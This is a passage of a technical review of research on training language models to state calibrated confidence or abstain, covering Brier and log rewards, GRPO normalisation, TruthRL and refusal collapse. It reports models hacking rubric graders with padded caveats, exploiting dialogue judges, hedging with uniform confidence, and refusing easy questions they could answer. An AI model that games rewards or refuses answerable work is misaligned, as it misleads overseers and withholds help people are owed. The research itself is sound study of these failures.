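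Despite its name, the "pure Brier" reward in this experiment includes one point for correctness. An answer with confidence q earns 2q − q² if it is correct and −q² if it is wrong. Chandak and colleagues point out that Damani and colleagues use the same reward for training. A model never gains by conceding under this reward, so the collapse was a learning failure and not reward hacking.

Chandak and colleagues attribute the models' giving up on hard questions to a weak incentive to explore. An honest guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 more than "Unknown" on average. With the extra point for a correct answer, it earns 0.11 more.

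Overconfidence early in training may also have contributed. If the model has a 10% chance of being right but states a confidence of 0.6, an attempt earns 2 × 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.36 = −0.24 on average, so "Unknown" is better until the model learns to state lower confidence. With the same 10% chance, an attempt beats "Unknown" under the first reward only if the stated confidence is below 0.2. The extra point raises that limit to 0.43, so the model can be more overconfident and still do better by guessing.

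Some of the "Unknown" answers probably cost nothing, because the model had no real chance on those questions. But the extra point also raised accuracy, so the model had been giving up at least some answers it could have got right. (For yes-or-no questions, Chandak and colleagues kept the plain Brier score. The model states only the probability of "yes" there, so it can't choose an answer that is certain to be wrong.)

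The abstention rates for Qwen 3 (4B) suggest a similar failure. Training with equal weights barely changed how often the model abstained on hard questions, leaving the rate at 25%, while training for correctness alone cut it to 6%. Accuracy on hard questions was 18.9% with equal weights and 21.3% with correctness alone. Equal weights don't reward abstaining, but they gave the model too little incentive to abstain less than it did before training.

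A reward can also be non-hackable and still lead to a large loss of accuracy. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) with the Brier-log hybrid, which penalizes overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. The model reached 26% accuracy on DeepMath, compared with 42% when trained on correctness alone. The hybrid gives roughly half as much reward as equal weights for an honest attempt at a very hard question, which may have slowed learning. The model's ECE was only 0.03, so the calibration score again did not reveal the problem.

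A model's accuracy can fall even when it hasn't given up. Damani and colleagues trained one model on mathematics after a short warm-up on 500 worked examples, and its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the warm-up. They read its responses and found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against arbitrary numbers raised accuracy to 49.8%. Formatting errors also distorted Qwen 3 (4B)'s results on DeepMath, where the version trained for correctness alone scored only 45%.

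### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is to give correctness enough weight. Equal weights kept accuracy within about one percentage point of correctness-only training in several experiments by Damani and colleagues:

| Model and training data | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, equal weights | ECE, correctness only | ECE, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
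| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA-Modified | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA-Modified | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The forecasting experiment weighted correctness even more heavily, at twice the weight of the Brier score. This raised accuracy without changing the calibration-based score on the held-out questions.

Clipping, or setting a minimum confidence, can make the log score safe. At full weight, the minimum would have to be about 0.27, which would prevent the model from reporting serious doubt. Tan and colleagues instead trained with the reduced weight of about 0.19, which requires a minimum of only 1/203. Their scoring program never recorded a confidence below 1/202, so it already enforced this minimum.

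The smaller Brier weight worked on HotpotQA-Modified, where Qwen 2.5 (3B) reached 41.9% accuracy, compared with 42.0% under correctness alone. But it also made calibration worse, with an ECE of 0.10 compared with 0.06 under equal Brier weights. Calibration worsened more on the hard third of BigMath, where ECE was 0.30 instead of 0.19.

Another approach, which Damani and colleagues adopted from earlier work by Stangel and colleagues, is to avoid applying the calibration reward to the answer itself. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of each one. Damani and colleagues repeated the run that had fallen to zero accuracy, but applied the Brier reward only to the tokens in which the model analyses its uncertainty and states its confidence, so the reward could no longer directly make an empty answer more likely.

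| Training of Qwen2.5-7B, tested on HotpotQA | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier only, whole response | 0% | not defined | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Brier only, confidence tokens | 62.0% | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Correctness only, with a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Correctness − Brier, whole response | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Limiting the reward to the confidence tokens preserved the answers, but the confidence carried little information. Its AUROC was barely better than chance, and a constant confidence of 0.62 would have had the same Brier score of 0.24. The model stopped conceding but hedged almost uniformly. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point because its responses have become less varied, and that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may improve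 each other.

The separation is more complete when a second model judges the first one's answers, as in the third row of the table. The answering model then cannot increase its reward by conceding. On mathematics, this arrangement distinguished right from wrong answers better than equal weights did (AUROC 0.78 versus 0.67). It did worse than equal weights on unfamiliar datasets after training on HotpotQA (0.58 versus 0.68), and it requires training and running two large models.

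DCPO, a method from Ma and colleagues' *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), also separates the two objectives. Its calibration reward is the negative distance between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Without smoothing, the distance to a single right-or-wrong outcome would push confidence towards 0 or 1. If the smoothed measure were the success rate across eight answers to a question, and three were right, the target would be 0.375. Tan and colleagues object that this reward is not a proper scoring rule, so stating honest confidence may not earn the highest reward. If it were the only reward and applied to the whole response, it would also still favour giving up, since a model that always answers wrongly can easily match its accuracy by stating a confidence of 0.

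### The limits of small models

The models in these experiments are small, with at most about 8 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters and turned off the models' separate reasoning mode. Some runs were also short. Qwen 3 (4B) trained for 200 steps on HotpotQA-Modified, and by the double-weighted rule it was still losing 0.09 per hard question at the end. It could have earned more by conceding more often, so a longer run might have produced a larger loss.

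Larger models could exploit the reward more or less than smaller ones. A more capable model gets more questions right, so there are fewer on which conceding increases its reward. It may also be better at identifying those questions, and could then concede them without the losses on easy questions that made the exploit noticeable in Qwen 2.5 (3B). Damani and colleagues suspect that larger models are more likely to give wrong answers on purpose under a calibration-only reward. Comparing Qwen 2.5 (3B) with Qwen 3 (4B) can't isolate the effect of size, because their prompts and length of training also differed. A better test would train several sizes of one model family with the same double-weighted reward and report accuracy separately for questions above and below the 50% break-even point.

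## Training experiments on uniform confidence and vague wording

A model can hedge while attempting every question, either by stating much the same confidence for all its answers or by wording them so loosely that a grader rarely marks them wrong. Under a strictly proper score, uniform confidence earns less than honest confidence whenever the model can tell easy questions from hard ones. Training should therefore remove uniform confidence, but in practice it often removes only part of it.

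### Confidence that barely changes with difficulty

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with RLCR, the reward that gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model shifted between a few frequently used confidence values until they roughly matched its average accuracy, but it did not learn which answers should get lower confidence. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on Math500, a much easier set of problems, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

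The most common confidence values were high, so this is uniform overconfidence rather than cautious blanket hedging. Reporting honest confidence would bring a higher reward, so the behaviour is a learning failure in any model that can distinguish easier problems from harder ones.

Wang and colleagues blame the shortage of low confidences before reinforcement learning, which leaves training little to reinforce. Inside the model, each possible confidence value has a number that determines how often the model states it. The average reward pushes that number up or down by

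share of attempts that state the value × (average reward for that value − average reward overall).

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being correct, and the model gives a confidence of 0.9 in 99% of its attempts and 0.3 in the other 1%. On the Brier part of the reward alone, 0.3 averages −0.21 and 0.9 averages −0.57. At these frequencies, the push towards 0.3 is about 0.0036. If the model gave the two values equally often, the push would be 0.09, or 25 times as strong. At the 1% rate, 92% of groups of eight attempts would not include 0.3.

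Their remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model on examples that use the full range of confidence values. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence label halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own result (1 or 0). If the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, its correct responses get 0.7 and its wrong ones 0.2, so the labels still average 0.4. Because 61% of the labels were exactly 0 or 1, Wang and colleagues drew equal numbers of examples for each label. The model learns reasoning only from correct responses, but learns confidence from all responses.

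Reinforcement learning with the same RLCR reward then worked better than it had without the extra stage. Across eight mathematics tests, ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.09, AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86, and the correlation between a test's mean confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.96. Because the reward was unchanged, these results support the view that uniform confidence was a learning failure.

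### Replacing the written number

In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem is made worse because a model that writes its confidence as text picks the number partly at random. If a model writes 0.6 half the time and 0.8 half the time for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, its expected Brier score is 0.01 worse than if it always wrote 0.7. The reward therefore favours settling on one number for each answer. It doesn't favour using the same number for different answers, but the models that Fan and colleagues trained with RLCR and DCPO mostly did so. The RLCR model used so few values that a user accepting only answers above a chosen confidence had just 15 possible cut-offs in mathematics and 12 in programming.

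The models' probabilities held some information about correctness that their written confidence numbers left out. Fan and colleagues replaced each written number with the average of the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. Without further training, AUROC in mathematics rose from 0.83 to 0.85 for the RLCR model, and from 0.78 to 0.86 for a model trained on correctness alone. The written numbers were therefore more uniform than the models' probabilities justified, though only slightly after RLCR.

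Their remedy, CREDO, dispenses with the written number. It reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and calculates

confidence = probability of "high" ÷ (probability of "high" + probability of "low").

This number is a differentiable readout, meaning that it changes smoothly as the model's parameters change, so training can calculate which parameter changes would bring it closer to a target. The target for each attempt is halfway between that attempt's result and the average result for the question. If the model writes out a number instead, training can only score the value it wrote.

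| Qwen3-8B, mathematics, one training run each | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, written number | 68.2% | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| Two reserved tokens, trained through the reward | 69.5% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Correctness only, with a separately trained confidence output | 70.2% | 0.11 | 0.90 |

CREDO's confidence values allowed 372 cut-offs in mathematics and 932 in programming. But a finer scale was not enough on its own. When trained only through the reward, the same two tokens had a worse ECE than RLCR. The last row suggests a simpler option, which is to attach a confidence output to a model trained for correctness. This gave most of CREDO's calibration gain, and because the output plays no part in training the answers, it does not reward the model for changing them.

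### Cases where confidence became more informative

In their test results, Wang and colleagues found that AUROC was higher after RLCR than before it, and Fan and colleagues found the same. The flat AUROC in Wang and colleagues' training run therefore makes RLCR look worse than it is.

| Test of Qwen3-8B | ECE, untrained | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, correctness only | AUROC, RLCR |
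|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Wang and colleagues, other subjects | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Fan and colleagues, programming | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Correctness training alone produced much of the AUROC gain in Fan and colleagues' experiments, but almost none of it in Wang and colleagues'. The gain was smallest on subjects outside the training data, where the RLCR model also remained badly overconfident.

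In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same reward on factual questions. Accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.05. The share of wrong answers given with confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The Brier score shows that the model did more than lower every confidence to the same modest level, which could also have produced both of these drops. A constant confidence of 0.358 would have scored 0.23, and the trained model scored 0.17.

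Guo and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity as it stated its confidence. The untrained model already had a weak internal signal related to confidence, but it mostly stated high values whether its answer was right or wrong. Training made its stated confidence follow the signal more closely. This fits the AUROC gains that Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues measured under the same reward. Calibration training can therefore make confidence more informative, even if the model still uses few values and transfers poorly to new subjects.

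### Comparing five proper scores

Under every strictly proper score, a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true belief, but the scores differ in how much they penalize particular mistakes. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether these differences affect what a model learns. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, to forecast yes-or-no news events, using a different score as the reward in each run. The model trained on 7,076 questions and then forecast 965 new ones.

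Besides the log and Brier scores, the researchers used the spherical score, which divides q, the probability given to the actual outcome, by √(q² + (1 − q)²). They also used two scores from the beta family, which concentrate the penalties on a chosen part of the probability scale. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near 50%.

| Training reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
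|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

None of the rewards produced blanket hedging. The event happened in 28.5% of the test questions, so a forecaster who always said 28.5% would have had a Brier score of 0.204 and an AUROC of 0.5.

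The Beta(8,8) score improved calibration least, probably because few forecasts were in the range it emphasises. Under this score, a small misreport around 10% is penalised less than a thousandth as much as an equal misreport around 50%. Honest reporting is still optimal, but the model has very little incentive to correct low forecasts, so the remaining miscalibration is a learning failure.

The small differences between the other scores deserve less weight, because each row comes from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs three times, the average AUROC was 0.740 for both. The log runs had a slightly better average Brier score (0.165, against 0.166) and still had the lower ECE (0.043, against 0.066). A statistical breakdown of the errors suggested that forecasts from Brier training carried more information about the outcomes, while those from log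 training had less bias and less random variation. Log training may therefore suit someone who acts on a single forecast, and Brier training someone who averages several.

### When training produces overconfidence

A proper score can also fail to prevent exaggerated confidence, depending on how the training algorithm uses it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Its standard form also divides each response's advantage over that average by the spread of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that this division causes overconfidence, and Turtel and colleagues later left it out to preserve the incentives of their scores.

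Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group contains two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.8. Under the Brier score, 0.8 does better by 0.05 if the event happens and worse by 0.15 if it doesn't. On average, 0.8 does worse than the honest forecast of 0.7 by 0.01. Dividing by the spread of the group's scores makes the two margins equal. The forecast of 0.8 then wins 70% of the time and loses by the same amount only 30% of the time, so training favours it. The same arithmetic favours 0.9 over 0.8. In larger groups the two margins aren't exactly equal, but training still favours overconfidence.

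Bereket and Leskovec first trained a very simple model on 20 categories of event, each with its own probability. Trained with the division, the model ended up forecasting 1% for every category with a probability below 50% and 99% for every category above that. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. ECE was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Two other algorithms did as well on ECE as GRPO without the division, and accuracy hardly differed.

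This is a learning failure, because the log score used as the reward did not favour extreme forecasts, and the reward on separate validation questions began to fall early in the run that used the division. RLCR training typically uses the same division, so it may contribute to the high confidence that Wang and colleagues observed. The effect could be weaker in RLCR, because attempts at the same question can be right or wrong independently, whereas all forecasts of one event share an outcome.

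Stated confidence can also vary from question to question without predicting correctness well. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight released models without training them. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. For some of the models, Kumaran could also measure the probability assigned to the chosen answer, which showed no reliable difference of this kind.

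Even a model with honest confidence would show some difference if it abstained whenever its confidence was below a cut-off, so Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without a reasoning stage, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This suggests that stated confidence partly reflects a model's readiness to stand by an answer, regardless of the evidence for it. One of these models, Gemma 4 31B, stated a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test on which none of the four got more than half right. The experiment didn't compare training rewards, so it can't show whether such confidence earned more reward during training or was a learning failure.

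### Wording that satisfies a grader

Words usually express confidence less precisely than numbers. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with RLCR to say "low", "medium" or "high", its AUROC in mathematics was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for probabilities with two decimal places. A simple program can rarely check longer answers, so developers often have another model assign the reward using a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for the answer to a particular question.

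In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong grader. A panel of three stronger models then graded the same answers. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often all three disagreed when the training grader judged a criterion newly satisfied. With the weak grader, the disagreement rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

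In many of these mistakes, the grader gave credit for vagueness. In about 35% of them, it accepted something the answer only implied or left out. In another 21%, it accepted an answer on the right general topic that didn't make the required claim. The weak grader's reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off, so the model was hacking the reward. However, the answers grew longer and made more factual claims, and the experiment doesn't show that their wording became vaguer.

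A stronger grader doesn't help if the rubric rewards the wrong things. In these rubrics, criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalize errors or unwanted content only 8.6%. A model can easily earn points by adding a caveat. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), 8.4% of the weight was for safety statements, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can satisfy with a stock disclaimer.

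After training with the strong grader on medical questions, the model satisfied 42.5% of the inclusion criteria by weight, up from 27.6%. These criteria cover facts and formatting as well as disclaimers. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, while the same judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. This was also reward hacking, and it led the model to say more. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

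Giving several answers at once is another way to hedge. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes models trained to continue a conversation, with a small model as the judge. The models learned to hack the reward by exploiting the judge. Some replies offered several possible lines of dialogue in parentheses, while others added unnecessary questions or repeated what the other speaker had said. The researchers filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but new tricks appeared. All the tricks worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use for training.

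Other countermeasures change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding some criteria at random at each training step, so that the model never trains against the same list twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts, on the grounds that methods applied during training leave the faults in place. Hiding criteria could make it harder for the model to tailor its answers to a particular list, but it can't add a missing penalty for irrelevant caveats.

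### Fewer claims or more claims

For long factual answers, a natural reward is precision, the share of claims that evidence supports. Precision alone favours answers that make few claims. An answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.75, while one with only three safe, supported claims scores 1.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) counters this with a reward that has three parts:

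F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0).

T is the number of claims, F is the number that evidence supports, and λ and μ are weights. In the example, the first part alone still favours the short answer, by 0.75 to 0.71. With λ = 0.1, the second part adds 0.28 to the detailed answer and 0.14 to the short one, which reverses the order. According to *Only Say What You Know* (2026), the extra parts are meant to prevent degenerate solutions such as very short answers.

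*Only Say What You Know* also describes a stricter, all-or-nothing reward that penalizes an answer for any factual inconsistency. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims has a 36% chance of having no errors, and one with five claims has a 77% chance. This reward therefore also favours making fewer claims. A penalty for straying from the original model limits how far training can shorten the answers, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

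A more direct remedy is to penalize omissions. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards coverage as well as truthfulness. It builds a checklist of verified facts that the original model was able to state, so a model that omits them to avoid errors loses reward.

Adding a reward for detail creates the opposite incentive, to pad an answer with true but irrelevant claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reproduced five training methods, including FactGRPO, which uses the three-part reward. In the reproduction, 36% of the model's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims. The formula counts such claims in full, so they can earn extra reward unless the judge penalizes them. The usual factuality tests also give credit for irrelevant claims, and removing those claims lowered measured precision by 4 to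 15 percentage points across the methods that gave long answers.

Amatya and colleagues also saw a small shift towards fewer claims when they used FactGRPO's original set-up with a tenth of the published training. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, while supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per answer. The reward stayed flat, so there is no sign that making fewer claims increased it, and the run was too short to show what full training would do.

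FAITH, another of the five methods, produced the clearest case of shrinking answers. Its reward accepts any answer that appears within the reference answer. If the reference were "12 March 1921", "1921" would earn full credit, so a less specific answer is safer and earns just as much credit. The method also trains the model on very short sample answers. When Amatya and colleagues gave the model questions that called for long answers, it replied with a single word. The model had learned to answer briefly on short questions, where the reward made brevity safe, and it kept doing so on long-answer questions, which the reward had never scored.

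## Training experiments that reward "I don't know"

A refusal to answer is the only response that can't contain a factual error. If a reward gives "I don't know" its own score, training can reinforce refusals like any other output. Some models trained this way have become more selective about what they answer, but others have stopped answering questions they could get right.

### Fewer wrong answers with TruthRL

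*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a ternary reward with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5. Training used CRAG, a collection of factual questions, with and without search results in the prompt.

| Llama 3.1 (8B) on CRAG | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| With search results, before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
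| With search results, correctness only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| With search results, ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| No search results, before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| No search results, correctness only | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| No search results, ternary reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

With search results, the ternary reward more than halved the wrong answers and still raised the share of correct ones. The score, correct answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, rose from 5.3 to 37.2. Training for correctness alone produced 3.7 points more correct answers but 20.1 points more wrong ones. On a subset of questions that almost no method got right, the ternary model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the correctness-only model got nearly all of them wrong.

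A model could also reduce its errors by refusing indiscriminately, so it matters which questions it declined. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, repeated the training with three models on three sets of factual questions, without search results. On average, the original models had got 84% of the declined questions wrong. About 16% of the refusals therefore gave up an answer that the original model had right, far below the 50% at which declining stops being worthwhile under this rule. (The average could still hide some easy questions among the refusals.)

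Reinforcement learning also carried over to new tasks better than imitation did. R-Tuning, an older method, trains a model to imitate "I don't know" responses on questions it previously failed. When Wei and colleagues tested an R-Tuning model on grade-school mathematics, it declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before the training. Their own model, trained with reinforcement learning, declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

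They also varied the reward for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns a, the answering threshold is (1 + a)/2, so rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 give thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The trained models abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions, respectively, so abstention at least rose with the threshold. But the model trained with −0.5 scored only 23.1 per 100 questions under its own scoring rule, while the model trained with 0 would have scored 25.2 under that rule.

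### The abstention trap

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) got very different results with the same ternary reward. They trained Llama 3.1 (8B) on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, without giving it search results. With batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. Larger batches avoided complete refusal, but accuracy still dropped early in training.

Gao and colleagues trace this to the way GRPO compares each response with its group's average. Early in training, most of the groups that could teach the model about abstaining contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always scored above average in them. Far fewer groups contained a correct answer, which would have counteracted this effect. Once every response is an abstention, all responses earn the same reward, and the algorithm has no differences to learn from. Gao and colleagues call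 this the abstention trap.

Refusing every question earns 0 per question under the ternary reward. In the main comparison, the same model trained with the same reward avoided complete refusal and scored 23.4 per 100 questions, so the run that collapsed into refusal was a learning failure. Even the successful run got only 34.9% of questions right, compared with 56.3% after training for correctness alone.

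### Why refusal spreads to easy questions

Che and colleagues model the choice between answering and refusing as a gate. The model answers with probability a, which depends on an internal number v:

a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

The model answers 50% of the time at v = 0, 88% at v = 2, and 0.7% at v = −5. A small change in v changes the probability of answering, a, by a(1 − a) times as much, so a barely changes when the model almost always or almost never answers.

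With a penalty of L for a wrong answer, an answer with a chance p of being correct earns m = p(1 + L) − L on average, and refusing earns 0. The expected reward is a × m, and training pushes v in the direction of m with a strength of

a(1 − a) × |m|.

The usual penalty for straying from the original model is based on a measure called KL divergence. If β is the weight of this penalty and v₀ is the gate's original setting, it pulls v back towards v₀ with a strength of

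a(1 − a) × β × |v − v₀|.

Both expressions contain a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01%. As the gate closes, the distance from v₀ grows much more slowly than a(1 − a) shrinks, so the safeguard weakens along with the reward signal, and neither can readily reopen the gate.

The KL penalty for complete refusal is also surprisingly small. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, the divergence is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, which lowers the score by only 0.02 per question at β = 0.01. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would make the penalty grow without limit as the share of questions answered approached zero, so the model would keep answering some of them. Standard training doesn't measure it that way.

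The collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The model decides whether to answer through shared internal machinery with a limited range, so a push towards refusing one question also affects others.
- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

Che and colleagues prove that removing any one of these prevents the collapse in the class of models they analyse. For example, if each question had its own gate, that gate would settle at v₀ + m/β. With a small β, this value would be high for questions worth answering and low for the rest.

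Suppose a wrong answer loses 4.5 points, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at about 0.82. Of 100 questions, 80 are hard and 20 are easy. The model has a 25% chance of being right on each hard question and a 95% chance on each easy one. On average, answering a hard question loses 3.125 points and answering an easy one gains 0.725.

| Policy | Expected points, 100 questions |
|---|---|
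| Answer everything | −235.5 |
| Refuse everything | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 14.5 |

Refusing everything brings 94% of the improvement that perfect selectivity would bring.

The average reward during a collapse is minus the answer rate, a, times the average loss per answer, so it rises towards zero as the model stops answering. When a is small, the training update to v is proportional to a, and so is the effect of v on a. The answer rate therefore falls at a speed proportional to a², which makes it shrink roughly like 1 divided by the training time. Doubling the training time roughly halves the remaining losses, so the training curve levels off just below zero.

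The model can recover from this collapse, because the few answers it still gives can teach it which questions are worth answering. But recovery time grows exponentially with how far the shared parameters have to move.

### How group normalisation replaces the penalty

GRPO divides by the spread of a group's rewards, which can make forecasts overconfident. Che and colleagues show that this division can also erase the penalty for wrong answers.

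Suppose a group has G responses, of which one is an answer with reward r and the rest are refusals with reward 0. The group's average is r/G, and its standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G. Subtracting the average from r and dividing by the standard deviation gives

+√(G − 1) if the answer is correct, and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong.

The size of r cancels out. With eight responses, a correct answer gets +2.65 and a wrong one gets −2.65, whether the penalty is 1, 4.5 or 9. So once answers are rare, every penalty has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the threshold moves to one half.

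With a penalty of 4.5 points for a wrong answer, an answer with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.65 points on average, so the model should decline. But the normalised signal favours answering, because the answer is right more often than wrong. With a penalty of one third of a point, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 25%, but the normalised signal discourages answering when that chance is between 25% and 50%.

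The intended penalty still matters when answers are common. With a penalty of 4.5, the two effects oppose each other on questions that the model has a 0.5 to 0.82 chance of answering correctly. Training lowers the answer rate until a typical group contains about one answer, and raises it again if it falls further. The model ends up answering these questions about once in every G attempts, where G is the group size, so their refusal rate depends on the group size rather than the penalty.

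Some versions of GRPO discard groups whose responses all earned the same reward and sample new groups. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't help, because the average update per sampled response stays the same.

### The collapse in real models

To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 (1.5B) on short factual questions with a penalty of 4.5. The training mix was 80% hard questions, which the model got right 15–35% of the time, and 20% easy ones, which it got right at least 90% of the time. Each response had to start with one of two single-token symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read off the exact probability of an answer. Their training algorithm didn't divide by the spread of rewards, so normalisation could not be the cause of any collapse.

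They then tracked 500 easy questions held out of training. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. The model could still answer correctly. When the researchers ruled out refusal and sampled 256 answers to each question, an average of 94–97% were correct at every stage they checked.

The control runs removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty and the random choices. The median probability of answering stayed at 1.000, so losses on hard questions had caused the refusals on easy ones. By the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was zero and the gradient of the KL penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the reward gradient at the same step was 108.

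Qwen2.5 (7B) behaved differently in a single run. When offered the option to refuse, it initially answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. By step 10 it was answering about one easy question in 10,000, and it stayed there for roughly 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943, when its median probability of answering an easy question returned to 1.0. The mean was only 0.65, so it still declined many easy questions. In the control run, the median reached 0.93 within ten steps and then rose to 1.0.

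The collapse was a learning failure, since answering only the easy questions would have earned more than refusing everything. The larger model's recovery shows that training could move towards such a policy, but a developer who stopped at 5,000 steps would have missed the recovery.

### A reward that barely controls coverage

A developer might hope to correct excessive caution by lowering the reward for abstaining. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training separate copies of Qwen2.5 (7B) with abstention rewards of −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 and 0. A correct answer always earned 1 and a wrong one always lost 1, so the confidence thresholds for answering were 0, 0.05, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5.

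When the reward for abstaining was −1, the same as for a wrong answer, the models answered almost every question. At −0.9, the share they answered dropped abruptly on all three sets of questions, even though answering still had the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being correct was above 5%. Raising the reward for abstaining further had little effect, and sometimes the share answered even rose.

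A broader comparison used three models and rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for saying "I don't know". Coverage, the share of questions a model answered, varied by less than 5 percentage points across the rewards in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, Qwen2.5 (7B) answered 19.5% of questions with the lowest reward and 23.2% with the highest, although a higher reward should have led it to answer fewer.

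Group normalisation probably explains much of the abrupt drop. In a group of wrong answers and abstentions, a gap of 0.1 between their rewards gives abstention the same normalised advantage as a gap of 1. Raising the abstention reward from −1 to −0.9 therefore trains the model towards refusal at full strength in those groups. Groups with a correct answer still train it towards answering, but a model that is rarely right produces few of them. Results on CRAG may be more orderly because the search results made more questions answerable.

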